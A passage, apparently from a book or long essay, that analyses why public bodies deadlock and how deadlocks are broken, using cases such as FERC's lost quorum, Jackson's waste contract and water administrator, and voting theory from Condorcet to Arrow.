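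Consumers Energy put the net cost of the orders up to 30 June 2026 at $259 million, after subtracting $239 million in market revenue, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (2026). That is about $640,000 a day. By November the company had spent more than $300 million, Walton reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant online* (2026). It wants to recover the money from customers in Michigan and ten other states. An environmental group that joined the lawsuit says the plant also emitted about 2,000 tons of sulphur dioxide between the first order and the end of June 2026.

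### A court ruling on an expired order

Michigan, two other states and several environmental groups went to court in July 2025. On 11 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the department had exceeded its authority. The judges held that an emergency is a risk to the grid that requires an immediate response from the department "in particular", instead of from the states. The mere possibility of a shortage, with no details of how severe or likely it was, did not qualify. The court said some slow dangers could qualify, such as a deteriorating nuclear plant that might cause a serious outage in three years, if somebody had to act now and the state would not.

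The ruling struck down only the first order, which had expired on 21 August 2025, four weeks after the challengers filed their petitions. An end date is supposed to limit an emergency power, but it can also protect that power from review, because each order expires long before a court can rule on it. The department renewed its order for a coal plant in Washington state on the day of the ruling, and renewed the Campbell order two months later.

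In October the department asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the judges were wrong to make it defer to the states. West Virginia and twelve other states supported the request, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*. The court refused on 4 December, according to Goldberg's *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order* (2026). The department could still go to the Supreme Court. Lawsuits over other plants are pending. In one, Tri-State and Platte River (2026), two co-owners of the Craig plant in Colorado, object to the order that keeps their plant available.

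A bill in the Senate, S. 4337, would allow an order to delay a plant's retirement only if the grid operator asked for it and nothing else could meet the emergency. That would have ruled out the Campbell orders without affecting most of the orders issued for storms and heatwaves.

### The cost of false alarms

On 13 January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a warning of an incoming missile to phones across the state. The agency had no message ready for cancelling a false alarm and took 38 minutes to send a correction.

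Anyone who acts on uncertain warnings must accept some false alarms or miss some real dangers. Suppose a waterworks installs a sensor that detects 99% of contaminations and gives a false alarm on 1% of clean days. If contamination occurs on one day in 1,000, then over 10,000 days the sensor will detect about 10 contaminations and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven will be real.

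Whether the town should act on every alarm depends on the cost of acting. If a boil-water notice costs $200,000 and each contamination it catches would otherwise have cost $5 million, then 110 notices that catch ten contaminations cost $22 million and prevent $50 million of harm. If the town instead shuts down the waterworks each time, at a cost of $1 million, it spends $110 million to prevent the same harm. A sensitive trigger therefore makes sense for a cheap, brief action but not for a drastic one. Even then, the notices only work if residents keep boiling their water after ten false alarms in a row, which is doubtful.

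Officials will accept too many false alarms if other people pay for them. An energy secretary would take much of the blame for a blackout, but Consumers Energy's customers may pay for a plant that turns out to be unnecessary. It is also hard to tell afterwards whether an alarm was false. Wright maintains that keeping coal plants available "has prevented blackouts and likely saved lives", and he can credit the orders for every month without a blackout. The department cites the 1.4 million megawatt-hours that the Campbell plant generated from January to May 2026 as evidence that the region needs it. That is about 28% of what the plant could have produced at full power, and it doesn't show that anyone would have lost power without the plant.

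### Do strong emergency powers save lives?

Flint and Campbell cannot show whether strong emergency powers usually do more harm than good. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have looked for a pattern across countries. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018), they built an index from the emergency provisions found in about nine in ten constitutions. A constitution scores higher the more advantages it gives the executive, for example by letting a president declare an emergency without parliament's approval or by expanding the government's power to limit rights.

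In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt compared constitutions' emergency provisions with the number of people killed in natural disasters. Using regression to hold other factors constant, they found that in disasters of similar severity, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. The harm was greater where an emergency was easier to declare. They had not expected this, and think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for increasing their power.

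Other explanations are possible. A country with weak public services and frequent unrest may write strong emergency powers into its constitution and also lose more people in an earthquake. Constitutions change rarely, so the comparison is largely between countries that differ in many other ways. The severity of a disaster is hard to measure separately from the quality of the response. Governments also don't always use the constitutional powers the index measures, and South Africa's government did not use them during the COVID-19 pandemic.

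The study is therefore weak evidence that strong powers cause deaths. It is somewhat better evidence that they don't save many lives, since a large benefit should have shown up unless the countries with strong powers were also much worse prepared. It has little bearing on a delegation as narrow as load shedding.

### Must the executive lead?

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that courts and legislatures should defer to the executive in a crisis because it can act quickly, keep secrets and get the best information. They argue that judges, who know less, will block some good measures by mistake. They see no reason to believe that officials weigh liberty against security any worse in an emergency than at other times. They also doubt that emergency powers tend to accumulate, since governments have often given them up after wars.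 In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they add that law restrains modern presidents only weakly, and that the main restraints are elections and public opinion.

In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), Elaine Scarry, a professor of literature at Harvard, argues that people act quickly and well in an emergency when they have deliberated and practised beforehand. Someone trained in resuscitation already knows what to do when a stranger collapses. Communities in rural Saskatchewan agree in advance how they will help each other after a disaster. She argues that constitutional procedures, such as the rule that Congress declares war, can work in the same way, and that a leader who claims there is no time for them is asking citizens to stop thinking.

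Scarry also compares two of the planes hijacked on 11 September 2001. The passengers of United Flight 93 learned of the other attacks by phone, discussed what to do, voted and fought the hijackers within about half an hour. The military did not stop the plane that hit the Pentagon. The passengers' response is good evidence that a group can deliberate quickly, but not that rehearsal helps, because they were improvising.

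The Texas freeze of 2021 partly supports both sides. Control-room staff had to act faster than any committee could, but their authority and plan came from rules that others had adopted beforehand, so Scarry could also cite the case.

Flint is strong evidence against deference. The managers did not need to act quickly, since eleven months passed between the switch to the river and the council's vote. They were also badly informed, although good information is one of the main reasons Posner and Vermeule give for trusting an executive. Elections did not restrain the state either. The governor who appointed the managers won a second term in November 2014, and Flint's residents made up only about 1% of Michigan's population.

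Campbell partly supports Posner and Vermeule's claim that law restrains the executive only weakly, because the department lost in court and then renewed its order. But it offers little support for their argument that the executive should lead. That argument depends largely on the need for speed, and Consumers Energy had announced the closure four years in advance.

Scarry's view has its own problems, because people can rehearse for the wrong danger. The firefighters at Lac-Mégantic were following instructions when they shut down the locomotive. In Hawaii, a drill caused the false alarm.

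The dispute is hardest to settle for emergencies that last a few hours to a few days, when a well-practised council might decide in time but an unpractised one probably would not. Many towns rehearse evacuations and power cuts with their staff. A town could test Scarry's idea in one evening by giving its councillors an invented pump failure and timing how long they take to reach a valid vote on whose water to ration.

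## Why do public bodies deadlock, and what happens to the service meanwhile?

A council that has rehearsed making decisions quickly can still deadlock. Deadlock has five common causes: a tie, a rule that requires more than a simple majority, a requirement that several people or bodies each agree, a missing quorum, and a dispute over who has the right to decide. What happens to the service in the meantime depends on the default outcome when no decision is made, which a statute or contract may have set years earlier.

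### The arithmetic of deadlock

If four members each vote yes or no by tossing a coin, six of the 16 equally likely results are two against two, so the members tie 37.5% of the time. Six members would tie 31% of the time. An odd number of seats prevents ties only while every seat is filled and every member votes.

A supermajority rule requires a larger share of the votes than a simple majority, often 60% or two thirds. Suppose each of nine councillors supports a plan with probability 0.6, independently of the others. At least five will support it 73% of the time, which is enough for a simple majority, but at least six, the number needed for two thirds, will support it only 48% of the time. In the US Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes. On 30 September 2025, a bill to keep the federal government funded got only 55 votes, and much of the government shut down the next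 day.

A *veto player* is a person or body that can block a policy change by refusing to agree. A change can be more likely to fail than to pass even when each veto player is likely to agree. For example, if seven veto players each agree independently with probability 0.9, all seven agree only about 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

A *quorum* is the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid. FERC, the US energy regulator, has five seats and a quorum of three, so when two seats are empty, one more resignation stops it from voting. Members who expect to lose a vote can also prevent it by staying away.

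In a dispute over jurisdiction, each side may be able to make a decision but regard the other's as invalid. Another vote does not help, because the sides disagree about whose votes count. A court usually has to settle the question.

These probabilities assume that members decide independently, but real members belong to parties, answer to the same voters, read the same staff reports and talk to each other beforehand. In the autumn of 2021, FERC's four commissioners split two to two over a new power exchange, with Richard Glick and Allison Clements opposing James Danly and Mark Christie, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Advanced Energy United, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023). The same two pairs had split over an electricity auction two weeks earlier, JD Supra reports. Four members tie half the time if they always vote in two fixed pairs and each pair tosses one coin, but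 never if they all follow the same staff recommendation.

Seven veto players who rely on the same engineers may agree much more often than 48% of the time, and two with conflicting interests may never agree. The calculation also excludes bargaining, in which members can amend a proposal until enough of them accept it.

### When every rule loses to another

A council with all its members present and no tie can still have trouble settling on a rule. In the invented town that had to choose a load-shedding rule, each district looked only at its own losses, and the least-cost rule won. Suppose instead that the voters form three equal blocs with wider concerns. The first mainly wants to save money. The second wants as many people as possible to share the burden. The third wants to protect patients who depend on medical devices, and its second choice is the least-cost rule, with the savings spent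 on batteries for those patients' homes.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | Least-cost | Proportional | Protective |
| Sharing | Proportional | Protective | Least-cost |
| Patients | Protective | Least-cost | Proportional |

The savings and patients blocs prefer the least-cost rule to the proportional one. The savings and sharing blocs prefer the proportional rule to the protective one. But the sharing and patients blocs prefer the protective rule to the least-cost one. So whichever rule the town adopts, two thirds of its voters would prefer the same alternative. The French mathematician Condorcet described this *voting cycle* in 1785.

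The council can still decide when there is a cycle. Many councils vote between two options and then put the winner against the third. In a cycle, the order of voting determines the result if everyone votes sincerely. A chair who favours the least-cost rule can start with a vote between the proportional and protective rules. The proportional rule wins and then loses to the least-cost rule. A chair who favours the protective rule can get it by leaving it until last. If the council lets the losers reopen the question at each meeting, it may never settle on a rule.

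Cycles are probably uncommon. If three voters rank three options at random, a cycle appears in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%, and real opinions are usually more orderly. In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting cannot cycle if the options lie along a single line, such as from cheapest to most expensive, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from her favourite in either direction. The patients bloc does not fit this pattern because it prefers both the cheapest and the most expensive rule to the one in between. A dispute over a single number, such as a chlorine target, is therefore less likely to cycle than one that mixes money, fairness and medical risk.

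The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a better way of combining people's rankings could avoid the problem. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), he considered methods that turn any set of individual rankings into a collective ranking without cycles. He proved that with three or more options, no such method can meet all three of these conditions: if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B; the order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two; and no single voter's preferences always prevail.

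Arrow's theorem shows that the cycle is more than a fault in one voting procedure. A council could switch to a points system, giving each voter's first choice two points and the second choice one. This always produces a consistent ranking, but the order of two options can reverse when voters change their opinion of a third. It would not help the town, where the rules would tie at three points each.

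With only two options, a simple majority meets all the theorem's conditions. With three or more, one option often beats each of the others head to head, and majority voting then gives a clear answer. The theorem therefore does not imply that democracy is impossible or that election results are arbitrary. It also applies only to methods based on rankings. Other methods can take into account how strongly people prefer each option, though this gives people a reason to exaggerate. Software that combined residents' rankings would face the same limits as a returning officer counting by hand, so the theorem is not an argument for letting software choose.

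### Why inaction is not neutral

If a machine keeps applying its old rule through a deadlock, the rule's effects can change as conditions do. Suppose a benefit system pays households that earn less than $20,000 a year, and prices rise by 4% a year for five years while the legislature is deadlocked over a new limit. By then, $20,000 buys only what about $16,400 bought at the start. A household that was earning $18,000, and whose wages have only kept up with prices, now earns about $21,900 and gets nothing. Legislators who wanted to cut the benefit have done so by blocking every bill. The software applies the old limit without reporting that it now excludes households it used to cover, which a caseworker might have raised with her manager.

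If a vendor retrains a learned model in the meantime, residents may live under a rule that the council neither approved nor debated.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company that serves more than 10 million people, spent most of 2025 without a quorum on its board. WFAE's *TVA board lacks quorum after Trump fires 2 board members* (2025) reports that President Trump had fired two members within a week. TVA said its regular operations would continue unaffected, but its bylaws prevent a board without a quorum from starting new programmes or changing the company's "existing direction", according to Nashville Scene.

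While seats on the board were empty, data centres and factories were moving into the region, and forecasts suggested that it would need between 30% and 80% more generating capacity within a decade. In October, Capito (2025), who chaired the Senate committee considering new board members, listed what TVA could not do in the meantime, including approving supplies for large new users and adopting its long-term plan. She had a reason to stress the damage because she wanted the Senate to confirm the president's nominees, but the bylaws support her main point. Beecher Local's *TVA reports solid financial results, acknowledges resource plan delays* (2026) puts the gap at nine months. TVA kept supplying electricity throughout, which probably made it easier to leave the seats empty.

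### FERC without a quorum, and FERC tied

Under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, a utility that wants to change a price or a term of service gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) 60 days' notice. The change then takes effect unless the commission acts.

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) lost its quorum in early 2017. Two commissioners had left in 2015 and 2016, and President Obama had not nominated replacements. President Trump then appointed a new acting chair, and the former chair resigned with effect from 3 February, leaving two commissioners, too few for a quorum, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Loss of Quorum at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2017). Without a quorum, FERC could not authorise gas pipelines or certain mergers of electricity companies, or adopt new policies. It also could not stop utilities' filings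 from taking effect automatically.

On its last day with the three members it needed to vote, FERC gave some of its powers to its staff. Its *Order Delegating Further Authority to Staff in Absence of Quorum* (2017) let them accept price changes provisionally, so that customers could get refunds if the commission later rejected the new price. Staff could also approve settlements that nobody contested. They could not rule on requests to reconsider a decision, so people who objected to a staff decision had to wait for new commissioners. Work that protected life or property, such as inspecting dams and responding to incidents at gas terminals, could continue without delegation. A third commissioner took office on 10 August, according to FERC's *News Release* (2017), and the commission could start voting on six months of delayed orders.

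The delegation protected customers from the normal default, but FERC could arrange it only because it expected the vacancy. A council that suddenly loses its quorum, for example because members fall ill, cannot meet beforehand to prepare.

Until 2018, nobody could challenge a change in court if it took effect because of a tie, since legally the commission had not decided anything. Congress then amended the act. If the commissioners are tied two against two or lack a quorum when the 60 days run out, the law now treats their failure to act as an order accepting the change. Each commissioner must publish an explanation, and opponents can appeal.

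Two major ties followed in the autumn of 2021. The first concerned PJM, which manages the grid for about fifty million consumers in thirteen states and the District of Columbia. At its auctions, PJM pays power station owners for promising to have electricity available in later years. PJM wanted to narrow a rule that set a minimum price for bids from some owners, including some that received state subsidies. The change took effect on 29 September because FERC's commissioners were divided, according to the agency's *Notice of Filing Taking Effect by Operation of Law* (2021). Power companies and two state commissions appealed. In *PJM Power Providers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023), the Third Circuit treated the commissioners' published statements as the reasons for the decision and upheld it.

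The second tie allowed an automated market to go ahead. Utilities in the south-eastern United States had negotiated each short-term power trade by telephone or electronic message. Nineteen of them proposed the Southeast Energy Exchange Market (SEEM), in which an algorithm matches buyers and sellers every 15 minutes and sets the price halfway between the bid and the offer. If a seller offers power at $30 and a buyer bids $40, they trade at $35, with an adjustment for power lost in transmission. Opponents argued that large utilities could use the entry requirements to shut out competitors.

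SEEM's agreement took effect on 12 October 2021 after FERC's commissioners tied on it, and a majority of them approved the related transmission terms the next month. The exchange opened in November 2022, and its algorithm had been matching trades for eight months when the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to FERC in July 2023. The court did so partly because FERC had wrongly rejected the opponents' rehearing request as late.

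The default greatly helped the companies that made these proposals. If four commissioners each voted by coin toss, at least three would vote yes 31% of the time. Because a tie also counts as acceptance, the change would take effect 69% of the time. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *FERC Deadlocked, SEEM Moves Forward* (2021) pointed out that blocking SEEM would have taken a majority against it. The default favors the proposing company, whichever political side supports the proposal. Danly and Christie supported SEEM and opposed PJM's change, while Glick and Clements did the reverse, and both proposals took effect. A customer who complains about an existing price doesn't have this advantage, because FERC must find the price unlawful before changing it, and a tie leaves it in place.

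### Who gains bargaining power

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) analyses decisions in which one side makes a proposal and the other can only accept or reject it. The second side must choose between the proposal and the default, even if it would prefer something else to both.

Suppose the deciding voter on a town council wants to spend $10 million a year on the waterworks and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. The manager proposes the budget and wants it to be as large as possible. If rejecting his proposal leaves last year's $9 million in place, she will accept anything up to $11 million, which is as close to her ideal as $9 million is. If rejection would leave only $4 million, she will accept up to $16 million. The worse the result of rejection is for her, the larger the budget the manager can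 get. Romer and Rosenthal applied the idea to school districts in Oregon, where a failed budget vote could leave too little money to open the schools.

The model assumes that the manager knows what the council wants and makes a single final offer. If the council can amend his budget, or expects a better one next week, his advantage shrinks.

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that policy becomes harder to change as veto players (those who can block a change) become more numerous and their preferences move further apart. Suppose three bodies must agree on how much of a town's electricity demand to exempt from automatic cuts. The present exemption is zero, and the bodies would prefer 10%, 20% and 30%. The one that wants 10% will accept any figure between zero and 20%, because all of these are closer to its preference than zero is. The other two would also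 accept higher figures, so all three can agree on anything in that range.

If a fourth body that wants 5% gets a veto, the limit falls to 10%. If the fourth body wants 15% instead, the limit stays the same, because that body would accept more than the most cautious of the other three would. The number of vetoes alone therefore does not determine the limit. If the town already exempted 20%, the original three could not agree on any change, since a move up or down would make at least one of them worse off.

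In a deadlock, the side that least minds what happens without an agreement has the strongest position, because it loses least by refusing. An automated service that keeps running therefore strengthens whoever likes the old rule, while a stoppage may strengthen whoever can best do without the service, such as a neighbourhood that can pay for private waste collection.

### Jackson: three weeks without waste collection

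Waste collection in Jackson, Mississippi, depended on lorries, crews and a contract, so it could not continue by default as a relay does. The mayor, Chokwe Antar Lumumba, wanted to give Richard's Disposal a six-year contract, which he said was 32% cheaper than the alternative. Four of the seven council members would not support it. He accused them of steering the work to the previous contractor, Waste Management. The council president, Ashby Foote, replied that it was the mayor who had a favourite, and that he should have proposed other bidders until one could get four votes, according to the Mississippi Free Press (2023).

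The dispute had started a year earlier over jurisdiction. On 1 April 2022, a judge ruled that only the mayor could normally negotiate a waste-collection contract and that the council could approve or reject it. That day, the council twice refused to approve a one-year emergency contract with Richard's. The mayor said he would veto the refusal and signed the contract himself. The Supreme Court of Mississippi held in *Chokwe A. Lumumba v. The City Council of Jackson, Mississippi* (2023) that a mayor can veto only what a council has adopted, so he could not veto the refusal. By the time the court ruled, on 9 March 2023, Richard's had been collecting waste for eleven months.

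The emergency contract was due to end on 31 March. At a special meeting the day before, the four members who did not support the company stayed away, leaving the council without a quorum. On 1 April they attended, and the council voted three to three with one abstention, the Jackson Advocate reports. The contract needed four votes, so the abstention had the same effect as a no, and collection stopped. At a later meeting the member who had abstained was absent, and the council tied three to three on another emergency contract, according to SuperTalk. The city faced a state fine of $25,000 a day, and the mayor said a new tender would take about 50 days.

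Foote accused the mayor of waiting until the last 48 hours so that the threat of uncollected rubbish would change a vote. Romer and Rosenthal's model explains why such a threat might work, since only the mayor could propose a contract and the default was very bad. But the council did not treat the offer as final and went to court for permission to negotiate with the other bidders.

On 17 April, talks requested by a judge produced a twelve-month contract with Richard's at roughly $808,000 a month, according to Magnolia Tribune. Waste360's *Jackson, Miss. Approves Emergency Contract for Trash Collection* (2023) reports that one of the members who had voted no said the price was lower than before. Both sides could claim a gain from holding out, since the mayor got the company he wanted and his opponents got a shorter contract that they said was cheaper. Residents, who could neither propose nor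 vote on a contract, had gone almost three weeks without collection.

### One objection in the Senate

The US Senate can pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent, but any senator can block this by objecting. If each of the 100 senators independently had a 1% chance of objecting, a bill would pass this way 37% of the time.

On 16 September 2026 Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to use this procedure for his AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would require any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a way to shut it down. The company would decide whether to use it, unlike under the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He argued that the duty was so open-ended that it could cover search engines and medical software,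 and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into tools that analyse prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay.

Paul's objection blocked a shortcut but did not defeat the bill, which could still go through committee and an ordinary vote, though that route is slow and may need 60 votes. Eight days later, a congressman introduced a House bill of the same name, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that another Republican objection had blocked a different AI safety bill, from the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, by 1 October.

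While the Senate does nothing, this bill places no duty on developers, and each company decides whether to build a shutdown control. That suits companies that do not want the obligation, whatever Paul's reasons were. Still, his question about prescriptions was fair to ask before a law covers a whole industry. Unanimous consent lets one senator stop a bad bill or a good one, and it gives a frivolous objection the same force as a careful one.

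### Services that continue and services that stop

The federal shutdown of October and November 2025 disrupted some payments but not others. Social Security pensions continued because their funding does not depend on a yearly vote. Food benefits for about 42 million people do depend on one, and many recipients got their November payment late or only in part. The computers could have made both payments, but the legal authority to spend the money was different for each.

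| Deadlock | What continued | What stopped or had to wait | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERC, 2017 | Safety inspections; new prices, provisionally | Pipeline approvals, some mergers, new policies | Six months |
| TVA, 2025 | Electricity supply under existing plans | The long-term plan; approvals for large new users | About nine months |
| Congress, 2025 | Social Security pensions | Part of November's food benefits; many federal offices | 43 days |
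| Jackson, 2023 | Other city services | Waste collection | Almost three weeks |

The deadlocks that stopped a service people needed every week ended sooner. Four cases are weak evidence that a painful default forces agreement, though the pressure on Jackson's council was intense. The comparison is also unfair, because FERC and TVA needed the president to nominate new members and the Senate to confirm them, which can take months even without obstruction. Jackson's council already had all the members it needed.

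Pressure also does harm, mostly to people who have no vote in the dispute. A family that misses a month of food benefits cannot recover the meals when Congress agrees. A default that keeps the service going spares that family, but it lets officials postpone a decision for years, and the damage can be harder to see. If the shedding list is out of date, nobody may notice until a shortage, when a clinic that opened after the council last agreed on the list loses service.

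Many automated services have both defaults. A waterworks can run through a deadlock over its chlorine target because the controller keeps using the old one, but it cannot run for long through a deadlock over the contract that supplies the chlorine.

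## What can break a deadlock, and should the machine be allowed to?

A council that cannot agree on who supplies its chlorine needs a way to decide before the stock runs out. Constitutions, statutes and contracts contain many mechanisms for breaking such deadlocks. Each also affects how people behave beforehand, because a faction that expects to do better from the mechanism than from a compromise has a reason to stall.

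### Devices that produce a decision

The simplest way to break a deadlock is a casting vote. On 3 April 2019 the British House of Commons tied 310 to 310 on whether to hold more votes on alternatives to the government's Brexit deal. The Speaker, John Bercow, voted no, because by convention the Speaker does not create a majority for something the members have not agreed on. The vice-president of the United States, who breaks ties in the Senate, follows no such convention. In August 2022 Kamala Harris voted for her own party's climate and health bill, which passed by 51 to 50.

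Drawing lots takes even less time. In November 2017 two candidates for Virginia's House of Delegates each received 11,608 votes. An official drew David Yancey's name from a bowl, which gave the Republicans a majority of 51 to 49. Drawing lots gives both sides an equal chance, and this helps the weaker side, because a faction that expects to lose a vote can improve its odds to even by forcing a tie.

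A legislature can also agree beforehand on a default so unpleasant that both sides will want to avoid it. In 2011 the US Congress asked a committee of six Democrats and six Republicans to reduce future deficits by at least $1.2 trillion. If the committee failed, automatic cuts would be split equally between defence and domestic programmes, so each party would lose something it valued. It failed anyway, and the cuts began in March 2013.

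A gentler default is to extend the old arrangement. Spain's constitution automatically extends the previous budget if parliament has not passed a new one. In 2025 the government was still spending under the 2023 budget, which let it avoid a vote it might have lost.

In arbitration, an outsider settles the dispute. Michigan has required it since 1969 for pay disputes with police and firefighters, who may not strike. Suppose a union wants a 6% rise and the city offers 2%. An arbitrator who always splits the difference will award 4%, so the union can get 6% by demanding 10%. Michigan's law makes the arbitration panel adopt one side's last offer on each economic issue, which removes most of the temptation to exaggerate, because an extreme demand makes the other side's offer more likely to win.

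Putting the question to voters helps a side that has more support among them than in the legislature. In January 1986 Denmark's parliament rejected a treaty that would deepen European integration. The minority government called a referendum, choosing both the question and the timing, and about 56% of voters approved the treaty five weeks later.

New elections replace the people who could not agree, though voters may return the same factions. Israeli law dissolves parliament if it misses the budget deadline, as happened in December 2020. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had promised to hand his office to his coalition partner, Benny Gantz, in November 2021. An election before then would cancel the handover and leave Netanyahu in office during the campaign. Gantz accused him of holding up the budget for that reason, and Netanyahu blamed Gantz. The resulting election was the country's fourth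 in two years.

Article 81 of Germany's Basic Law lets a government legislate temporarily without a majority in the Bundestag. It applies when the chancellor has lost a confidence vote but the president has not dissolved the chamber. If the Bundestag rejects a bill that the government has called urgent, the president may declare a *legislative emergency* at the government's request and with the Bundesrat's consent. If the Bundestag then rejects the bill again, amends it in a way the government will not accept, or fails to pass it within four weeks, the bill becomes law if the Bundesrat agrees.

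The government can use this procedure for other bills, but only for six months and only once in a chancellor's term. It cannot use the procedure to amend or suspend the Basic Law. The Bundestag can end the procedure by electing a different chancellor, so it works against a majority that can block bills but cannot agree on a new chancellor. No government has used it. When Chancellor Olaf Scholz lost a confidence vote in December 2024, the president dissolved the Bundestag and Germany held an election.

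| Device | Who gains | Does it reward stalling? |
|---|---|---|
| Casting vote | The chair's side, or the status quo if the chair must support it | Yes, for a side that can force a tie and count on the chair |
| Lot | The side that would lose a vote | Yes, for the weaker side |
| Painful default | The side that minds it least | Little, if it hurts both sides about equally |
| Automatic extension | Whoever likes the old rule | Yes, for as long as the extension lasts |
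| Final-offer arbitration | The side closer to the arbitrator's view | Only for a side with a moderate offer |
| Referral to voters | The side with more public support, and whoever writes the question | Yes, for a side that is weaker in the chamber |
| New elections | Whoever leads in the polls or stays in office meanwhile | Yes, for both of these |
| Article 81 | A minority government with support in the Bundesrat | Not for the Bundestag; for the government, up to six months |
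| Outside administrator | Whoever appoints the administrator or shares the same aims | Yes, for a side that prefers the administrator to its opponents |

### Jackson's water manager

Jackson, Mississippi, has had an outside administrator for its water system since 2022. The city's council deadlocked over waste collection, but the administrator took over because the water system had broken down. The case is therefore better evidence of what an administrator does than of when to appoint one.

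The city itself agreed to the court order of 29 November 2022 that appointed the manager, Ted Henifin, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. He has full executive control, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). He can hire staff and sign contracts without following the usual civil service and city rules, while a federal judge supervises him and the system's money. In October 2023 the court added the sewers to his responsibilities.

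JXN Water (2026), the non-profit company Henifin set up for the job, reports that the system is stable and meets federal standards apart from brief local interruptions. It also reports that water production has fallen 20% since October 2023, probably because crews have repaired leaks. This is the manager's own account, but a stable supply is a large improvement on a system that had collapsed.

Residents cannot vote him out, however. A statement in the Mississippi Free Press objected that an unelected manager could award contracts with little or no competition. The judge also granted JXN Water a rate increase, while ordering it to pursue alternatives the city backed, according to Mississippi Today. Mayor John Horhn wanted the company to try improving bill collection and using federal funds that had already been approved before charging every household more.

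Returning the system has been harder than taking it over. In April 2026 the state created a regional authority to run it, with a board on which the city would not have a majority. The city asked the court to stop this. On 1 June the judge declined to block the whole law but issued an order protecting his own supervision. The city might also stall the new authority by refusing to lease it the pipes and plants, the Mississippi Free Press reports. In October Henifin's transition plan recommended a public authority (Howell, 2026, *JXN Water releases water system transition plan*). His company expects its control to end in 2027, about five years after an order that called him "interim", Mississippi Today reports.

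Jackson's arrangement is better than Flint's, because the city consented, a judge can overrule the manager, and residents' groups have joined the case. But nobody set an end date. Henifin, the manager, stays while the city and the state argue over his successor, so anyone who prefers him to the alternatives benefits from the delay.

### A three-stage design

A town could combine several of these devices for an automated service. If the council failed to renew an operating rule, the last approved rule would continue for 30 days, and then a tested fallback would apply until residents voted on a new rule. The 30-day extension would give the council time to bargain without interrupting the service, the fallback would keep the old rule from continuing indefinitely, and the vote would end the deadlock.

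The weak point is the fallback. Suppose a town's traffic signals give a busy bus route 10 extra seconds of green light in each cycle, under a rule that expires on 1 January. Three of the six council members represent drivers and want no extra seconds, while the other three represent bus passengers and want 20. After the first 30 days, a vote takes five months to organise, and each side has an even chance of winning it.

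The engineers have chosen the simplest possible fallback, a fixed timetable that gives buses nothing. If the council never agrees, the buses get 10 seconds for 30 days, none for 150 days, and whatever the voters choose for the rest of the year. Taking the year as 360 days and the expected result of the vote as 10 seconds, the average is:

(30 × 10 + 150 × 0 + 180 × 10) ÷ 360 = 5.8 seconds

If the drivers' side judges a deal by this average, it will refuse any compromise above 5.8 seconds, even though the town has been using 10. Stalling gives it five months of its preferred rule without winning a vote. Even if it were certain to lose the referendum, the average would be only 10.8 seconds, so stalling would still be much better for it than conceding 20 immediately.

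| Extra seconds under the fallback | Yearly average if the council never agrees | Who gains from stalling, compared with keeping 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | The drivers' side |
| 10 | 10 | Neither |
| 20 | 14.2 | The passengers' side |

The engineers' choice of timetable changed the expected result by more than four seconds, though it may have seemed purely technical. The obvious remedy is a fallback that keeps the last approved answer to the disputed question and simplifies everything else. For example, a fixed timetable can still give the bus route 10 extra seconds.

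The council could go further and choose a fallback that both sides dislike. Suppose the fixed timetable keeps the 10 seconds but delays all traffic, and each side dislikes the delay as much as losing six seconds on the bus question. Averaged over the year, five months of delay would be as bad for each side as losing 2.5 seconds. The drivers would then accept up to 12.5 seconds and the passengers as few as 7.5, which leaves room for a deal. But residents would sit in traffic while the council bargained, and a side that minded delays less would have the advantage.

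The wording of the final vote also matters. If each side writes one option, voters must choose between the two, as Michigan's arbitrators do. Suppose the deciding voter wants eight seconds. Between zero and 20, she will choose zero because it is closer. The passengers' side can win by offering 15 instead, and the drivers' side can answer with two. Each side has a reason to keep moving its offer closer to what she wants, provided it has some idea of what that is. The vote must still respect any protection that ranks above the operating rule, such as South's in the invented town. Otherwise, a side could use a deadlock to get around that protection.

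This design needs a fallback that can run for months. Many safe fallback states cannot, because engineers designed them for breakdowns. A waterworks that needs 36 shifts a day to pump by hand cannot keep that up for the five months it takes to hold a referendum. Its fallback should keep the automated controller running with its settings frozen, within health limits that neither side can bargain away.

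### The case for letting the machine decide

Residents might reasonably ask why they should wait for any of this when the automated system could choose a rule in seconds. During Jackson's waste dispute, most residents would probably have preferred collection by either company to no collection. The system would also treat like cases alike, whereas a council's answer may depend on who came to the meeting. Unlike councillors, it doesn't need votes or donations.

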